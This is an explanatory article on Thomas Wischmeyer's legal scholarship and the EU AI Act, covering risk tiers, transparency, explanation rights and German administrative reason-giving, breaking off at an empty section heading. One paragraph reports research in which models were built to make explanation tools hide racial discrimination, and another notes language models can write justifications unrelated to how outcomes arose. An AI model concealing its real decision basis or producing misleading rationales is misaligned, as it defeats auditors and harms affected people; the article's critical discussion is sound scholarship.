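# Thomas Wischmeyer on the European Union's regulation of artificial intelligence

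## Wischmeyer's work and the EU rules it addresses

Thomas Wischmeyer (born 1983) is a German legal scholar and professor of public law and administrative law at Humboldt University of Berlin. He works on German and European constitutional law, administrative law and information security law. According to Universität Bielefeld's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*, he was a research assistant at the Federal Constitutional Court, took his doctorate at Freiburg in 2014, joined Bielefeld as a junior professor in 2017 and became a full professor there in August 2020. His chair there covered public law and the law of digitalisation. His habilitation thesis, the second book traditionally expected of German professors, came out in 2023 as *Informationssicherheit* ("Information security"). In Berlin he is also an associate researcher at an institute for the study of digital society. The Weizenbaum Institute,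 in *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*, describes the guiding question of his work as how public authorities remain able to act effectively while they digitalise.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set out options for such a law in a White Paper of 19 February 2020 and published a full draft on 21 April 2021.

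Wischmeyer was writing about AI regulation before any of these texts existed, and had a small part in what led to them. In 2018 the German government appointed him to its Data Ethics Commission, an expert body. Universität Bielefeld reports in *Aktuelles* that the body handed over its opinion on 23 October 2019. The opinion proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems, from no special rules for harmless ones to a ban on the most dangerous. Four months later the European Commission cited that model in the White Paper. Because the opinion was the joint work of sixteen members, it is poor evidence of what Wischmeyer himself thought about sorting AI by risk.

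### What he has published on AI

Wischmeyer's own list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (2025), includes 54 research articles up to October 2025, some of them still in press. Six have artificial intelligence or "intelligent systems" in the title, and a few more deal with AI under another name.

Wischmeyer's earliest work on AI regulation is "Regulierung intelligenter Systeme" ("Regulation of intelligent systems"), a 66-page article published in 2018 in the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a leading German public law journal. A Chinese translation followed in 2021 and a Japanese one in 2022. In 2019 he published a chapter on predictive policing and, with Eva Herzog, an article on digital ethics in a democracy. In 2020 he and Timo Rademacher published an edited book, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In his chapter, "AI and Transparency: Opening the Black Box", he argued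 that lawmakers can draw on the law's long experience with human decision-makers, who are also partly opaque.

In 2020, Wischmeyer published two German chapters on the state as a user of AI. "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitekturen" is about the giving of reasons, and "Regierungs- und Verwaltungshandeln durch KI" is about government and administrative action through AI. A 2023 chapter covers a related subject, the state's digital responsibility towards its citizens. In 2025, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, he published three texts: one on generative AI and cybersecurity, one on ecological sustainability through AI regulation, and a short study of German law on facial recognition, written with Karl Mauer.

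No title on the list is about the White Paper or the 2021 proposal. The earlier version, Wischmeyer (2023), in *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge*, has none either, although it closed in February 2023, in the middle of the negotiations over the draft. The nearest entries are talks: "Artificial Intelligence Regulation" at the Hertie School in Berlin on 26 May 2020, three months after the White Paper, and "AI and Cybersecurity: A Regulatory Perspective" in Bielefeld in December 2021. He may well have discussed both documents on these occasions, but the titles don't show whether he did. Michael Strecker, from Wischmeyer's chair, surveyed the regulatory options in March 2021, sorting the building blocks of existing initiatives in *Recht Digital*, a journal Wischmeyer co-edits. Readers have to piece together Wischmeyer's own assessment of the EU's approach from his work on narrower subjects.

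There is little to add for the period after October 2025. Wischmeyer's publication list announces an essay for 2026 on knowledge about the future and an expanded new edition of his 2020 chapter on government and administration. The handbook containing that chapter, C.H.Beck's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Robotik*, came out in a second edition in May 2026, updated to include the AI Act. The publisher's notice lists a chapter with the same title but doesn't name chapter authors, so his own announcement is the only evidence that he wrote it.

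### From two criteria to a list of uses

In the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the future law was still a set of options. The Commission wanted binding rules for high-risk applications only, and it proposed to recognise these by two criteria that had to be met together. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* sets them out:

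- The application belongs to a high-risk sector. The law would list such sectors "specifically and exhaustively". The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
- The intended use, or the way someone deploys the application, is likely to raise significant risks. Legal effects on a person would count, as would a danger of injury, death or serious damage.

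The Commission illustrated the test with a hospital. Healthcare would be on the list, but appointment-scheduling software would stay outside the binding rules because a fault in it does not normally put anyone in serious danger. The Commission also allowed for exceptions, which a Mondaq commentary describes as "exceptional instances" in which an application could be high-risk whatever its sector. The Commission had in mind recruitment software and remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

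Under the White Paper's proposals, applications that met the test would have to satisfy requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and undergo a check before they were marketed. Developers of other applications could join a voluntary labelling scheme.

Critics questioned the definition of "high-risk". The Freiburg think tank cep, in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), approved of sparing low-risk applications but found "high-risk" too imprecise for legal certainty, because it was unclear when a risk becomes "significant". The Scottish Government, in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, called the two-part test clear and easy to understand but warned that its simplicity might cause trouble with complex uses. The exceptions to the test also suggest that it is too simple. A hiring program can do the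 same damage in a retail chain as in a hospital, and a test that starts from the sector will miss one of them without a special rule.

The 2021 proposal dropped the sector test. In its impact assessment, the European Commission had compared several designs, including a voluntary label, separate laws for individual problems, and mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose a single law with duties graded by risk, plus voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and this form of the risk-based approach has lasted. The draft prohibited four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. It defined the next tier, high-risk systems, by reference to product safety law and a list of specific uses. A third set of rules required disclosure, for instance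 that a person is talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Most other AI faced no new duties.

The draft Act was essentially a product safety law. It set requirements for companies to meet before they sold a system, but gave no rights to the people the system might be used to assess. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, partly changed this before adopting the Act. They required certain users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and added a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

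They also added rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The draft had classified systems by their intended purpose, which did not suit these models because they have no single purpose. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have stricter duties, including testing for and reducing systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

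### Who owes what under the AI Act

Most duties in the Act fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in a professional capacity. If a job centre buys a program that ranks applicants for training courses, the software company is the provider and the job centre is the deployer. A job centre that has its own program built can be both.

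Article 5 contains the prohibitions, and these bind private and public bodies alike. The list in the 2024 text is longer than in the draft. Besides manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring (now by anyone, not just authorities), it covers:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
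- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation.

The EU rules also generally forbid live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Police may use it to search for certain victims and missing persons, to avert a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

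Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU safety legislation and needs an outside conformity assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. The second is if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Marxen (2025), in conference slides on the Act, highlights five of them: education, essential public services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice. In all five, the deployer will often be a public authority. The other three areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment.

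A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The law still uses the vague word "significant", which cep criticised in 2020, but now in an exemption.

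Article 13's transparency duty requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. The article directly helps deployers but not the people a system assesses, such as someone who has applied for welfare benefits.

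Article 14 deals with human oversight. Here too the main duty falls on the provider, who must build the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act expressly names one psychological danger, "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

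Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from deployers that are public bodies, private companies providing public services, or firms using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must report the result to the market surveillance authority.

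Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These disclosures do not explain how a system reached a result.

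Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on output from an Annex III system, again excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the deployer clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide for one. The deployer can hardly explain more than it has learned from the provider, so in practice Article 86 depends on how well the provider has complied with Article 13.

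Much of this is not yet binding. The prohibitions in the 2024 text have applied since February 2025, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### A European regulation in German law

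The EU legislates mainly by directive and by regulation. A directive sets a goal, and each member state passes its own law to reach it. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, so German courts and authorities must apply it without waiting for the Bundestag to pass a law, and must set aside German rules that conflict with it.

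The Act leaves much to national law. Member states must designate supervisory authorities and set penalties, and they decide to what extent their own public bodies can be fined. The German federal government sent a bill for this purpose, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 13 February 2026. Member states also face a more political choice about whether to let police use live facial recognition within the exceptions in Article 5. Police cannot use it at all without a national law that allows it. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

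The AI Act regulates AI systems and the conduct of those who sell and use them, but it does not authorize public authorities to use them. A system that meets every high-risk requirement can still be unlawful for a tax or immigration office to use if the office lacks a legal basis or the procedure requires a human decision. German constitutional and administrative law and EU data protection law govern both questions.

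It is harder to say how much a member state may add to the Act's requirements. The Act harmonises the rules for AI across the internal market, and a national law that imposed further requirements on the same systems for the same purposes would risk conflicting with it. In *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, Botta (2025) examines what limits EU law and the German constitution place on one proposal, a German register of the AI that public authorities use. Botta thinks the administration needs more automation to cope with its growing workload and shortage of staff. The Act already obliges public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, so a national register would matter most for the many systems that are not high-risk.

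## Before the White Paper (2018 to early 2020): existing law and the transparency of AI decisions

Wischmeyer's article *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme* came out in July 2018, nineteen months before the White Paper. By then, self-learning computers were steering cars, predicting people's behaviour and getting steadily better at recognising speech. Constitutional, anti-discrimination, data protection and product liability law already applied to these machines, so Wischmeyer (2018) thought that the many people asking whether the law should regulate them were asking the wrong question. He wanted to know how the existing laws applied and whether they needed adapting.

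The constitution's guarantee of equality binds a city that uses software to pick out benefit claims for a fraud check, just as it binds the city when a caseworker picks them. Data protection law limits the records that the software may draw on. But it can be unclear whether older rules fit software. A 1985 directive required producers in the EU to pay for damage caused by defective products, but lawyers argued for years over whether software was a product. The EU settled this only in 2024, with a new directive that expressly includes software.

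Wischmeyer surveyed the debate and used it to develop guidelines for future AI regulation. He then turned to the lack of transparency, which many considered one of the most pressing problems.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Wischmeyer and Rademacher 2020), which he edited with Timo Rademacher, a public lawyer in Hanover, applies the same approach to the rest of the legal system. The book is dated 2020 but came out in late 2019, about ten weeks before the White Paper. It presents AI regulation as a concern for all lawyers rather than a separate specialism. Its sixteen chapters begin with questions that most AI systems raise, such as data protection, personal autonomy, discrimination and whether a machine could have legal personality, and then turn to particular fields, including social media, finance, healthcare, policing and tax. The editors observe that in policing and tax the state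 is also starting to use AI to regulate. The book's approach leaves room for a general law on AI but implies that such a law would be one layer among many.

### The case against a right to explanation

Wischmeyer calls most intelligent systems black boxes because it is almost impossible to find out which factors led to a particular decision. In 2018 many scholars wanted to give the people affected a legal right to an explanation. Some believed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already granted this right. The GDPR had begun to apply six weeks before his article appeared.

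The GDPR is less clear than that. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions take place, Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "right to an explanation" do not appear in these articles. The word "solely" also leaves a large gap, since a company can argue that a clerk who signed off the computer's recommendation made the decision. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* criticises the GDPR for making some of the relevant rights available only in limited cases, although the regulation sets out to protect fundamental rights.

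In 2014, under the data protection law that preceded the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required little of credit scoring companies when it ruled on what they must tell the people they score. A brief statement on how the scoring worked was enough. The company had to explain in the abstract how a high score related to the chance of getting credit, but not how it had arrived at an individual's score. Wischmeyer cites the judgment in his 2020 chapter on transparency and notes that legal scholars disagreed widely about what a company must disclose.

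In the 2018 article, Wischmeyer argues that a "subjective" right to explanation, as its supporters imagined it, is neither feasible nor desirable. In German legal usage, a subjective right is a claim that an individual can enforce in court, while objective law binds an authority or a company whether or not anyone has such a claim. Wischmeyer wants objective rules that establish organisations and procedures to let the competent authorities and the courts review machine decisions effectively.

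One of his reasons is that human decisions can almost never be fully explained either. Nobody can say exactly why an official believed one applicant and distrusted another, perhaps not even the official, and the law has never required anyone to know. German judges even deliberate in secret, and the parties receive a judgment with written reasons, which they can appeal. If supporters of a right to explanation want the true causes of a machine's decision, they are asking for something courts don't provide about their own decisions.

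A more modest right could still be useful. A person who suspects an error needs some information before asking anyone to review the decision, and an authority that supervises thousands of systems will not find every mistake by itself. In the 2020 chapter, Wischmeyer says more about what information would help such a person.

### Who should be told what

The chapter starts from the common complaint that nobody knows how to turn the call for AI transparency into workable rules. Wischmeyer thinks the task is easier than people assume, because experience with human decision-makers has given lawyers a realistic idea of what transparency rules can achieve and the legal instruments to achieve it.

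Transparency has several purposes, and Wischmeyer's notes cite case law on different ones. The German Constitutional Court has connected transparency with democracy, since voters cannot control what is hidden from them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has required contract terms that allow consumers to foresee what they will pay. Germany's highest administrative court held in 1981 that people can properly defend their rights against an authority only if they know the grounds for its decision. Another purpose is checking an AI system for racial bias, which requires information about many cases rather than just one.

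Different people should therefore receive different information. Wischmeyer warns against equating transparency regulation with individual rights to information. He regards these rights as one part of a larger structure governing how information flows through society. Some of the laws and proposals he mentions illustrate the range of options at the time.

A bill introduced in New York in 2017 would have required city agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to make decisions about people, and to let anyone test the systems with their own data. The law that the city council passed only set up a task force to study the matter. Most residents could have done little with the source code, and the code of a machine-learning system contains little information about what the system has learned from its data.

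France chose to inform the person affected. Under a 2016 law and a decree of the following year, an authority that uses an algorithm to reach an individual decision must disclose, in intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the variables it applied and, where appropriate, their weighting;
- the operations it carried out.

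The French rules have exceptions for legally protected secrets and national security. They work best for systems with a manageable number of variables. Wischmeyer quotes computer scientists who pointed out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Other laws require disclosure only to a supervisor. Since January 2018, investment firms in Germany have had to notify the authorities if they engage in algorithmic trading. A supervisor can employ experts and keep what it learns confidential, so it can receive far more information than the public could. Private auditors can do similar work. Wischmeyer describes how the reinsurer Munich Re and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence examined a start-up that used AI to detect fraudulent online payments. They checked its data,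 algorithms, statistical models and computer infrastructure, and the start-up was then offered insurance.

For individuals, the chapter considers a simpler form of explanation that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two co-authors had proposed. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if her income had been 5,000 euros higher. The bank can find this out by changing the inputs and watching the output, without examining the model's inner workings. The applicant learns what to correct, contest or improve.

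Wischmeyer also reports the limits that Wachter and her co-authors admitted. The bank could pick a counterfactual that is true but useless, such as one based on the applicant's age, when changing something else would also have got her the loan. Giving several counterfactuals would help. A larger problem is that counterfactuals, however many, cannot show whether the model treats women worse than men, because that takes statistics on many applicants. This is a good argument for his view that individual explanations cannot replace review by an authority. *If transparency is the solution* similarly concludes that harm to groups and to society can go unnoticed if transparency serves mainly to find out who was responsible for an error in a single decision.

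The chapter is less reassuring about the technology. Wischmeyer cites cases in which forensic experts from IBM and Tesla could not reconstruct why a system had malfunctioned. Companies also constantly update even conventional algorithms, so the version under examination may no longer be the one that made the decision. He judged that research on explaining AI was still at an early stage. In 2020 it was therefore uncertain how often reviewers could find out enough for a review procedure to succeed.

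### Trade secrets and fear of gaming

Companies often refuse to disclose how a system works because it is a trade secret. Authorities worry instead that people who know the rules will get around them. German tax law, for example, forbids tax offices from publishing details of the software that selects returns for closer checking if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

Wischmeyer treats the state and private companies differently. The rule of law and the principle of democracy commit public bodies to transparency and so limit what they may keep secret, a point on which the chapter draws on his 2018 article about executive secrecy. Private companies have fundamental rights, so the legislature must justify making them disclose information. He expects that it usually can, because the public interests at stake and the risks of a new technology mean that the interests of private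 operators will hardly ever prevail completely. The legislature must also protect the rights of people whom AI systems harm. This will typically require laws that ensure effective control, though the legislature has considerable discretion over how to do so. He would be stricter with companies whose power resembles that of a state, such as those that run privatised public spaces.

An authority can avoid part of the problem when it chooses its technology. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia developed their own program for predicting crime and used decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next step, so a person can follow the path from the data to the result.

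The argument about gaming looks weaker now than it did when Wischmeyer wrote. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes trade secrecy and the fear of gaming as routine excuses for deliberate opacity. Its authors had found in earlier work that people such as loan applicants and job candidates have limited power to game even the most transparent systems. This makes sense for many of the facts that count in such decisions, since an applicant who learns that a long record of repaid debts improves her score cannot quickly acquire one. It is less convincing for tax audits, where a taxpayer who knows the threshold for a check can claim just below it.

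The Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to give her what is in effect a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. EU law therefore now contains an individual right to an explanation, contrary to what Wischmeyer recommended in 2018. However, this right is much more modest than a right to know the full causes of a decision, and where secrets are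 in dispute it depends on the kind of official review he had called for.

### Are machines opaque in the way people are?

Wischmeyer's case depends on comparing machines with human decision-makers. If machines are opaque in a different way, instruments designed for people may not work on them.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people can challenge algorithmic decisions, concedes that human decision-making is opaque and often biased. But people have worked hard to understand how humans decide and what goes wrong, and have built institutions to deal with it. They are still discovering the problems with algorithms, such as embedded biases and meaningless correlations. For example, the rule that excludes a judge from a relative's case addresses a familiar human weakness. No comparable rule would have caught the fault that journalists reported in COMPAS, a program that American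 courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS received no information about race, yet among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The journalists needed more than 11,000 cases to show this, and the developer disputed their method.

This is a serious objection to the claim that transparency rules are easy to design. It is a weaker objection to Wischmeyer's preference for institutional review, because an authority with access to all the scores could have discovered the pattern, which no defendant could have found from an explanation of her own score.

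He offers a partial reply in his chapter. He quotes the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, for whom every human being is an excellent example of a device that one can use without knowing its algorithm. He also distinguishes causal explanations, which state what brought a decision about, from reasons, which state what is supposed to justify it. Both, he writes, need an institutional framework to be effective. On this view, whether somebody can demand and test the grounds for a decision matters more than whether a brain and a neural network are alike inside. But he allows that evolution may help explain why people can deal with one another without knowing what causes each other's decisions. If so, it has not prepared them to deal with machines in the same way, and the comparison between humans and machines is weaker than the rest of the chapter suggests.

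Philosophers have argued over whether critics of AI apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from machines than from people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) agrees with Wischmeyer that full transparency is too much to ask, but it also gives a reason to inform the individual, and his argument does not answer it. An opaque decision procedure, whether carried out by a machine or a human, can threaten people's autonomy even if it performs excellently and its results are open to negotiation. A woman who never learns why banks refuse her cannot plan around the refusal, however carefully an authority has checked the banks' software. Review by courts and supervisors protects her from unlawful decisions, but to run her own life she needs at least something like the counterfactual explanations in his chapter.

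Later research has shown a risk in relying on explanations that companies produce themselves. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues deliberately built discriminatory models and tested them with two popular explanation tools. One model based its decisions on race alone, but they could make the tools point to an irrelevant feature. A company could hide discrimination in the same way, and a customer would have no means of noticing. An inspector who can run the model on test cases has a better chance of detecting it.

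Large language models add a further difficulty because they can write reasons for their own results. The decision-making systems covered in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* already include models that produce assessments or decisions as text. Such a model can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome, whether or not the justification has much to do with how the outcome came about. Officials also sometimes justify their decisions after the fact, but a court can still hold the authority to its stated grounds and overturn the decision if those grounds are bad. With a language model, that safeguard would work only if someone in the authority read the text, checked it against the file and took responsibility for it.

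## From the White Paper to the draft law (2020 to 2023): AI in public authorities and the duty to give reasons

On 5 March 2020, two weeks after the Commission published the White Paper, Wischmeyer gave a lecture in Hamburg on how a public authority can justify a decision it reached with the help of AI. He spoke at a workshop for the eightieth birthday of Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court who has written widely on law and algorithms. The text, "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur" ("Artificial intelligence and a new architecture of reasons"), came out later that year in *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, edited by Martin Eifert.

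German lawyers distinguish between how an authority reaches a decision and how it presents the decision to the person concerned. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the presentation to include written reasons that state the essential factual and legal grounds. Wischmeyer thinks this duty serves both the rule of law and democracy. Officials must have an argument for their decision, and the argument has to come from the statute that parliament passed. The person concerned can judge from the reasons whether an appeal is worthwhile, and a court can check them.

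His main example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded program that several member states were testing at the time. An avatar questions travellers from outside the EU and films their answers, and an AI system looks for signs of lying in their faces and statements. (The AI Act now lists polygraphs and similar tools in border control as high-risk.) Nobody planned to let the program turn people away by itself. But if the law allows an officer to refuse entry for deception, the officer might rely on the program to establish that a traveller lied, and it is then unclear what reasons the officer should give for the refusal.

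Wischmeyer points out that only the individual calculation is opaque. Engineers understand the system's method and design, and can measure how often it is right. The authority can therefore say a good deal about the program in general, but cannot say why it flagged this traveller. In a footnote, Wischmeyer cites the White Paper for the related point that humans set the goals an AI system pursues.

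Wischmeyer again distinguishes reasons from causes. Reasons only have to show why the conditions in the statute are met, so an authority can usually justify a decision without explaining how it came about. This no longer works when the AI itself determines that one of those conditions is met, because the authority then has little to offer as a reason except the program's result.

### Traceability as an aim

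Wischmeyer partly accepts the objection that machines and people are opaque in different ways. One can question an official about a case, and people have to assume that they can in principle understand one another. Neither is true of current AI. But he thinks the difference is, in practice, one of degree. A border officer who is asked why a traveller seemed to be lying will rarely have much to say, and may not tell the truth. Officials also rely on devices they can't explain, such as breathalysers, because others have tested them.

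The argument is strongest for intuitive judgements like this one and weaker for the many decisions that officials can explain step by step. A caseworker who calculates a household's income can account for every figure, so replacing the calculation with an opaque prediction would deprive citizens of an explanation they can get now.

Wischmeyer concludes that the demand to make every individual case traceable has always been an aim to work towards rather than a strict rule. The "new architecture of reasons" consists of other rules that could together serve some of the functions of traditional reasons. Authorities would have to disclose when they use AI, inform the public about it and report to supervisors. People affected would have rights to information and to see their files. Supervisory authorities would need technical expertise, and judges would need training. Parliament could also write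 more precise statutes. Wischmeyer quotes the public lawyer Hanno Kube, who argues that the darker the procedure, the more clearly the decision must follow from the statute.

Wischmeyer admits that all this still gives people information only about a system's general reliability. Whether that is enough was an open question in Germany because of a ruling on speed cameras. In July 2019 the constitutional court of Saarland, a small federal state, overturned a speeding fine. The national metrology institute had tested and approved the type of camera, but the camera deleted its raw measurement data, so the driver could not have the individual reading checked. The court held that citizens must in principle be able to verify any technical process that the state uses against them, however small the penalty.

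Wischmeyer thinks the court turned an aim into a rule too quickly. It had relied on a Federal Constitutional Court judgment that the public must be able to check every essential step of an election held with voting machines. He objects that elections are exceptionally sensitive and don't provide a standard for all government use of computers. He prefers a comparison with the generalisations the law permits in mass administration. Tax and welfare offices often apply flat rates or assume a typical case without examining each person's circumstances, and some people lose out. The legislature must authorise this and may go further in welfare law than in criminal law. He thinks the legislature should likewise decide, field by field, whether a general test of an AI system is enough.

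Wischmeyer would weigh the harm to individuals against the benefits of the system, taking into account how far the new architecture makes up for the missing explanation. Harm includes side effects that nobody foresaw because nobody understood the causes at work, a problem for which the American lawyer Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "intellectual debt". Wischmeyer could accept losing some tools, such as intelligent video surveillance, but he thinks a general ban on opaque systems in public administration would be a capitulation to the technology.

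He concedes that this weighing lacks clear standards, which is a serious gap. Flat rates are public and anyone can work out how they apply, but a person whom an AI system places in the wrong group may not even know what the group is. The comparison therefore supports his view that the legislature must decide, but gives less support to the idea that people should put up with the result. On speed cameras, the Federal Constitutional Court has been more reserved than the Saarland court. In June 2023 it refused to hear a similar complaint because the driver had not adequately explained why a fair trial would require cameras that store their raw data. Wischmeyer wrote a case note on that decision too.

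### When the machine has to argue about the law

Wischmeyer next asks whether a machine could write the legal argument as well as establish the facts. He sees no objection in principle, because the law requires a defensible argument that follows accepted methods, whatever the moral status of its author. He compares the machine to a bad caseworker who copies passages from similar decisions without having understood the law. That is hardly ideal, but the authority has still given reasons if the argument is defensible.

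The method soon fails, though, because statutes are deliberately open in places, and whoever applies them has to make further choices and decide which circumstances matter. In 2020 Wischmeyer thought the technology was good enough for trivial cases at most. That estimate is now out of date, because large language models can produce detailed legal arguments on difficult questions.

His other objection applies however good the technology is. If an authority lets a system decide a contested legal question, it hands the choice to the machine or its designers, and neither has a democratic mandate to make it. "We don't have a transparency problem here but a legitimation problem," he writes in Eifert's volume. He leaves open whether somebody will find a way to make such delegation legitimate. Better models make the question more pressing, since an authority will be more tempted to delegate to a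 system whose arguments are usually sound.

### What he says of the Commission's plans

The lecture discusses the Commission's regulatory plans only in a footnote. Wischmeyer observes that the debate follows the model of risk-based regulation familiar from technology law, and that every plan includes transparency rules. He lists three questions that were still open, namely whether to regulate by sector or across the board, how to assess the risk of an individual system, and how far to rely on self-regulation. He adds that the White Paper had in principle adopted the thinking of the German Data Ethics Commission, of which he had been a member. He doesn't say whether he thinks the Commission's two-part test for high-risk applications is good, but the test was weakest on the first two questions he lists, and the 2021 proposal answered them differently.

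Wischmeyer never compared the White Paper with his 2018 guidelines, but the two have much in common. He had wanted objective duties and effective official review instead of an individual right to a full explanation. The White Paper likewise proposed duties for developers and users of high-risk AI and gave no such right to the people affected. Its rules on keeping records and training data would have given supervisors the material they need for the kind of review he wanted.

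The White Paper concentrated on checks before a system reaches the market. Wischmeyer also wanted the competent authorities and courts to be able to review the decisions that machines then make, and they can learn little about a particular decision from a certificate issued two years earlier. The White Paper was stricter than Wischmeyer on one point of human oversight. It gave the refusal of social security benefits as an example of a decision that only a human should take, whereas his lecture leaves room for machines to make simple administrative decisions and generate the reasons themselves. The AI Act did not adopt a general rule that only humans may refuse benefits.

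### German limits on automated decisions

Wischmeyer's 2020 handbook chapter, "Regierungs- und Verwaltungshandeln durch KI", covers the state's use of AI more broadly. In the lecture he refers readers to it on topics such as data protection, discrimination and data quality. According to C.H.Beck's table of contents, the chapter begins with the history of government computing since post-war cybernetics. It then covers security, financial supervision, tax administration and traffic control, as well as which tasks suit AI. The legal limits it discusses include the protection of personal autonomy, attention to the individual case, transparency and the giving of reasons, and bans on discrimination.

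Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Wischmeyer doubts that this draws the line in the right place, because some decisions without discretion require difficult weighing, while internal guidelines can make a discretionary decision routine.

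The duty to give reasons in section 39 has an exception for decisions made with automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case don't call for reasons. Wischmeyer notes that many lawyers regard the exception as dead law. He leaves open whether parliament could revive it for non-critical decisions made with AI.

Neither section had much effect on how German authorities were using AI in 2020. The fully automated procedures in tax and vehicle registration ran, as far as Wischmeyer knew, on conventional programs with fixed rules. Authorities used learning systems at a stage when there was not yet a formal decision to justify. The police used them to predict crime, and the migration office used them to search the transcripts of asylum interviews for information to pass to the security agencies.

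The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on one such early stage on 16 February 2023. Police laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed officers to link and search large stores of data by computer. The court held both provisions unconstitutional because they permitted serious intrusions on insufficient grounds. It found that linking data the police already hold is a new interference with privacy, because the analysis can produce new knowledge about people, including those not suspected of anything. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. The court regarded learning systems as especially intrusive because they can develop patterns of their own that officers find hard to check, and the state may lose control of them. The legislature must therefore set the main limits on data and methods itself.

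Wischmeyer published a two-page note on the judgment in *Juristische Schulung*, a journal for law students. The court's reasoning fits his 2020 argument in that parliament must decide how much opacity is acceptable and may allow less of it where the intrusion is greater. But the court derived this from the right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional basis of data protection, rather than from the duty to give reasons. That right applies to a search of police files even if the search never leads to a decision.

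### A refused benefit

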